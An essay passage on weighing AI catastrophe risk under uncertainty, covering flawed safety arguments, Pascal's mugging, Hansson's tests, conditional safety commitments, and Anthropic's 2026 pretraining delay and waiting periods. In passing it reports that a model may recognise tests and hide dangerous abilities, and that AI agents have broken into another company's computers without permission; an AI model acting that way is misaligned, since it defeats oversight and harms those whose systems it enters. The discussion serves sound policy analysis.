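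The chance that a safety argument is wrong limits how low a risk it can establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the Large Hadron Collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment was flawed. The same problem applies to Price's aviation standard for AI. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million only if the risk would be below 1 in 10,000 even if the argument were flawed.

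P(X|not A) is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, because nobody knows how dangerous something is when the argument for its safety fails. A flaw in a safety argument does not usually mean disaster. An American collider at Brookhaven ran for five years before anyone noticed that its safety analysis had neglected the survivors' bias that *Anthropic Shadow* describes. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the analysis and found that the risk was still extremely small.

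A second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 per cent of the time. An AI company might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that its controls would stop the model if it tried. But if both claims rest on tests that the model can recognise, both may be wrong for the same reason, and the second argument adds little.

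The formula also reduces very high estimates. Suppose an argument gives a 95 per cent chance of doom, the figure Yudkowsky puts forward as a minimum. If the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk is 1 per cent if it isn't:

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.198

The estimate falls to about 20 per cent, and in this case it depends mainly on the chance that the argument is sound. If that chance is 5 per cent instead of 20, the estimate falls to about 6 per cent. Doubt about an argument therefore weakens both kinds of confidence, but it does not make the danger negligible. A 20 per cent chance of human extinction would still be far worse than any risk governments knowingly accept.

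Yudkowsky could answer that his 95 per cent already allows for the possibility that he is wrong, so the correction would count the same doubt twice. But then, if the risk is only 1 per cent when his argument fails, he has to be about 95 per cent sure that the whole argument is sound, including its disputed claims about how training shapes an AI's aims. The sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent also may or may not include a margin for error.

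Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. They suppose that there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The report's estimate of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million, because the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right contributes almost all of the total.

### Tiny probabilities and mere possibilities

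If even a small chance of error can matter so much, anyone could seemingly demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. For example, a stranger might ask for your wallet and claim to have the power to save 10^20 lives in exchange. If you give this a chance of one in 10^15, the expected number of lives saved is still 100,000, so under a simple expected-loss rule you should hand over the wallet. If you refuse, the stranger can name a larger number.

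Price replies that the objection does not apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 12,000 times as high as his aviation standard. But a mugger could also claim that the probability was high. A better reason to treat the cases differently is that the mugger offers no evidence, whereas there is evidence for several premises of the argument about AI. AI does a growing share of AI research, and AI agents have broken into another company's computers without permission. The objection still works against someone who demands a large sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk and justifies it with the astronomical number of people who might live in the future.

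A related worry is about dangers with no known probability. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, as far as anyone can tell, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed this idea into a set of tests for when a mere possibility deserves weight:

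- *Asymmetry.* Is there more reason to expect the harm from one choice than from the other? Building a bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it. Releasing a new species of earthworm is much more uncertain than leaving it where it is.
- *Novelty.* Unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried.
- *Limits in space and time.* A possible harm matters less if it can only be local or brief.
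- *Interference with complex systems.* An ecosystem or the climate may never return to its old balance after a large disturbance.

Digital general intelligence would be new, people could copy it around the world in hours, and it would affect economies and governments that might not recover. The asymmetry test is harder to meet, since Cowen and others see large dangers in not building it. But those dangers, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, are mostly familiar, and people have other ways to reduce them. AI therefore meets Hansson's tests much better than the pencil or the bridge. The tests show that the possibility deserves some weight, but not how much.

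### Measures that do not need an agreed probability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may introduce useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies unprotected when the harm comes. Faster onset makes the dilemma worse because conclusive evidence may arrive with the catastrophe itself. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes measures that companies and governments have adopted.

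Some companies make conditional, or "if-then", commitments. A company might promise that if tests show its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without specified safeguards. People with very different estimates of the danger can agree to this. A sceptic expects the condition never to be met, and so expects to pay only for the tests, while someone more worried expects the safeguards to be necessary. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents explaining how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

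A company's commitment to apply safeguards if a test finds a dangerous ability works only if the test detects the ability and leaves enough time to respond. A model that recognises the test may hide the ability, and faster progress shortens the time between the warning and the danger. The safeguards therefore have to be ready before the warning comes, and someone outside the company should probably be able to check whether the condition for applying them has been met.

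Chan and colleagues recommend preparing in advance and acting as evidence emerges. Their first priority is better information. They suggest that governments consider requiring the leading AI companies to report to officials and outside auditors on how far they have automated their research. The reports would cover much the same indicators as those listed by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, along with any incidents involving the companies' internal use of AI.

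Governments could go further and require independent experts to test AI before companies use it internally, or place inspectors inside the companies. American regulators already do something similar with nuclear power stations and banks.

Unlike most other measures, reporting is useful whether the danger is large or small. Reassuring figures would weaken the case for stricter rules. But information alone does not stop anything, so Chan and colleagues also propose emergency plans, ways to pause particular research in data centres, methods of verifying international agreements, and possibly limits on how much AI may improve in a given period. They warn that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delays have drawbacks.

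In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It describes slowing down as an option that society may need. Developing that option requires much less sacrifice than using it, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree to develop it.

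A company can delay a model without any such system, as Anthropic decided to do in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. By contrast, OpenAI's two-week training pause, which Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in August, followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

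Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the eventual training run can presumably use what researchers learn in the meantime.

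Anthropic also announced an experiment that could have more effect. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation, proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both periods on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

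| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for the two middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting period applies throughout the acceleration. A waiting period achieves more than postponing a single training run because it applies again to every new model. Its effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

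Critics want a halt. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

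The comparison to driving in fog leaves out the other drivers, in this case rival AI companies. A reader of the announcement on LessWrong illustrated the problem with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. This is a reason for an agreement that binds everyone, which Lifland also wants. But any company that considers itself the most careful could use the same argument to justify continuing.

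Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would lead it to that belief, so outsiders cannot tell when the commitment would apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized an earlier slowdown at Anthropic on similar grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Another LessWrong reader asked whether the six-week delay was real, since a company that has just finished one round of pretraining might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Reports to an independent auditor could show whether the company had actually delayed its work.

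Even a three-day delay can pass the expected-loss test. If AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, as assumed earlier, about 49,000 people would die because of the delay. At the sceptics' probability of 0.12 per cent, the delay is worthwhile if six weeks of work on security and alignment removes about half a per cent of the danger, lowering the probability to 0.1194 per cent. At the worried experts' 20 per cent, the work has to remove only about 0.003 per cent of the danger.
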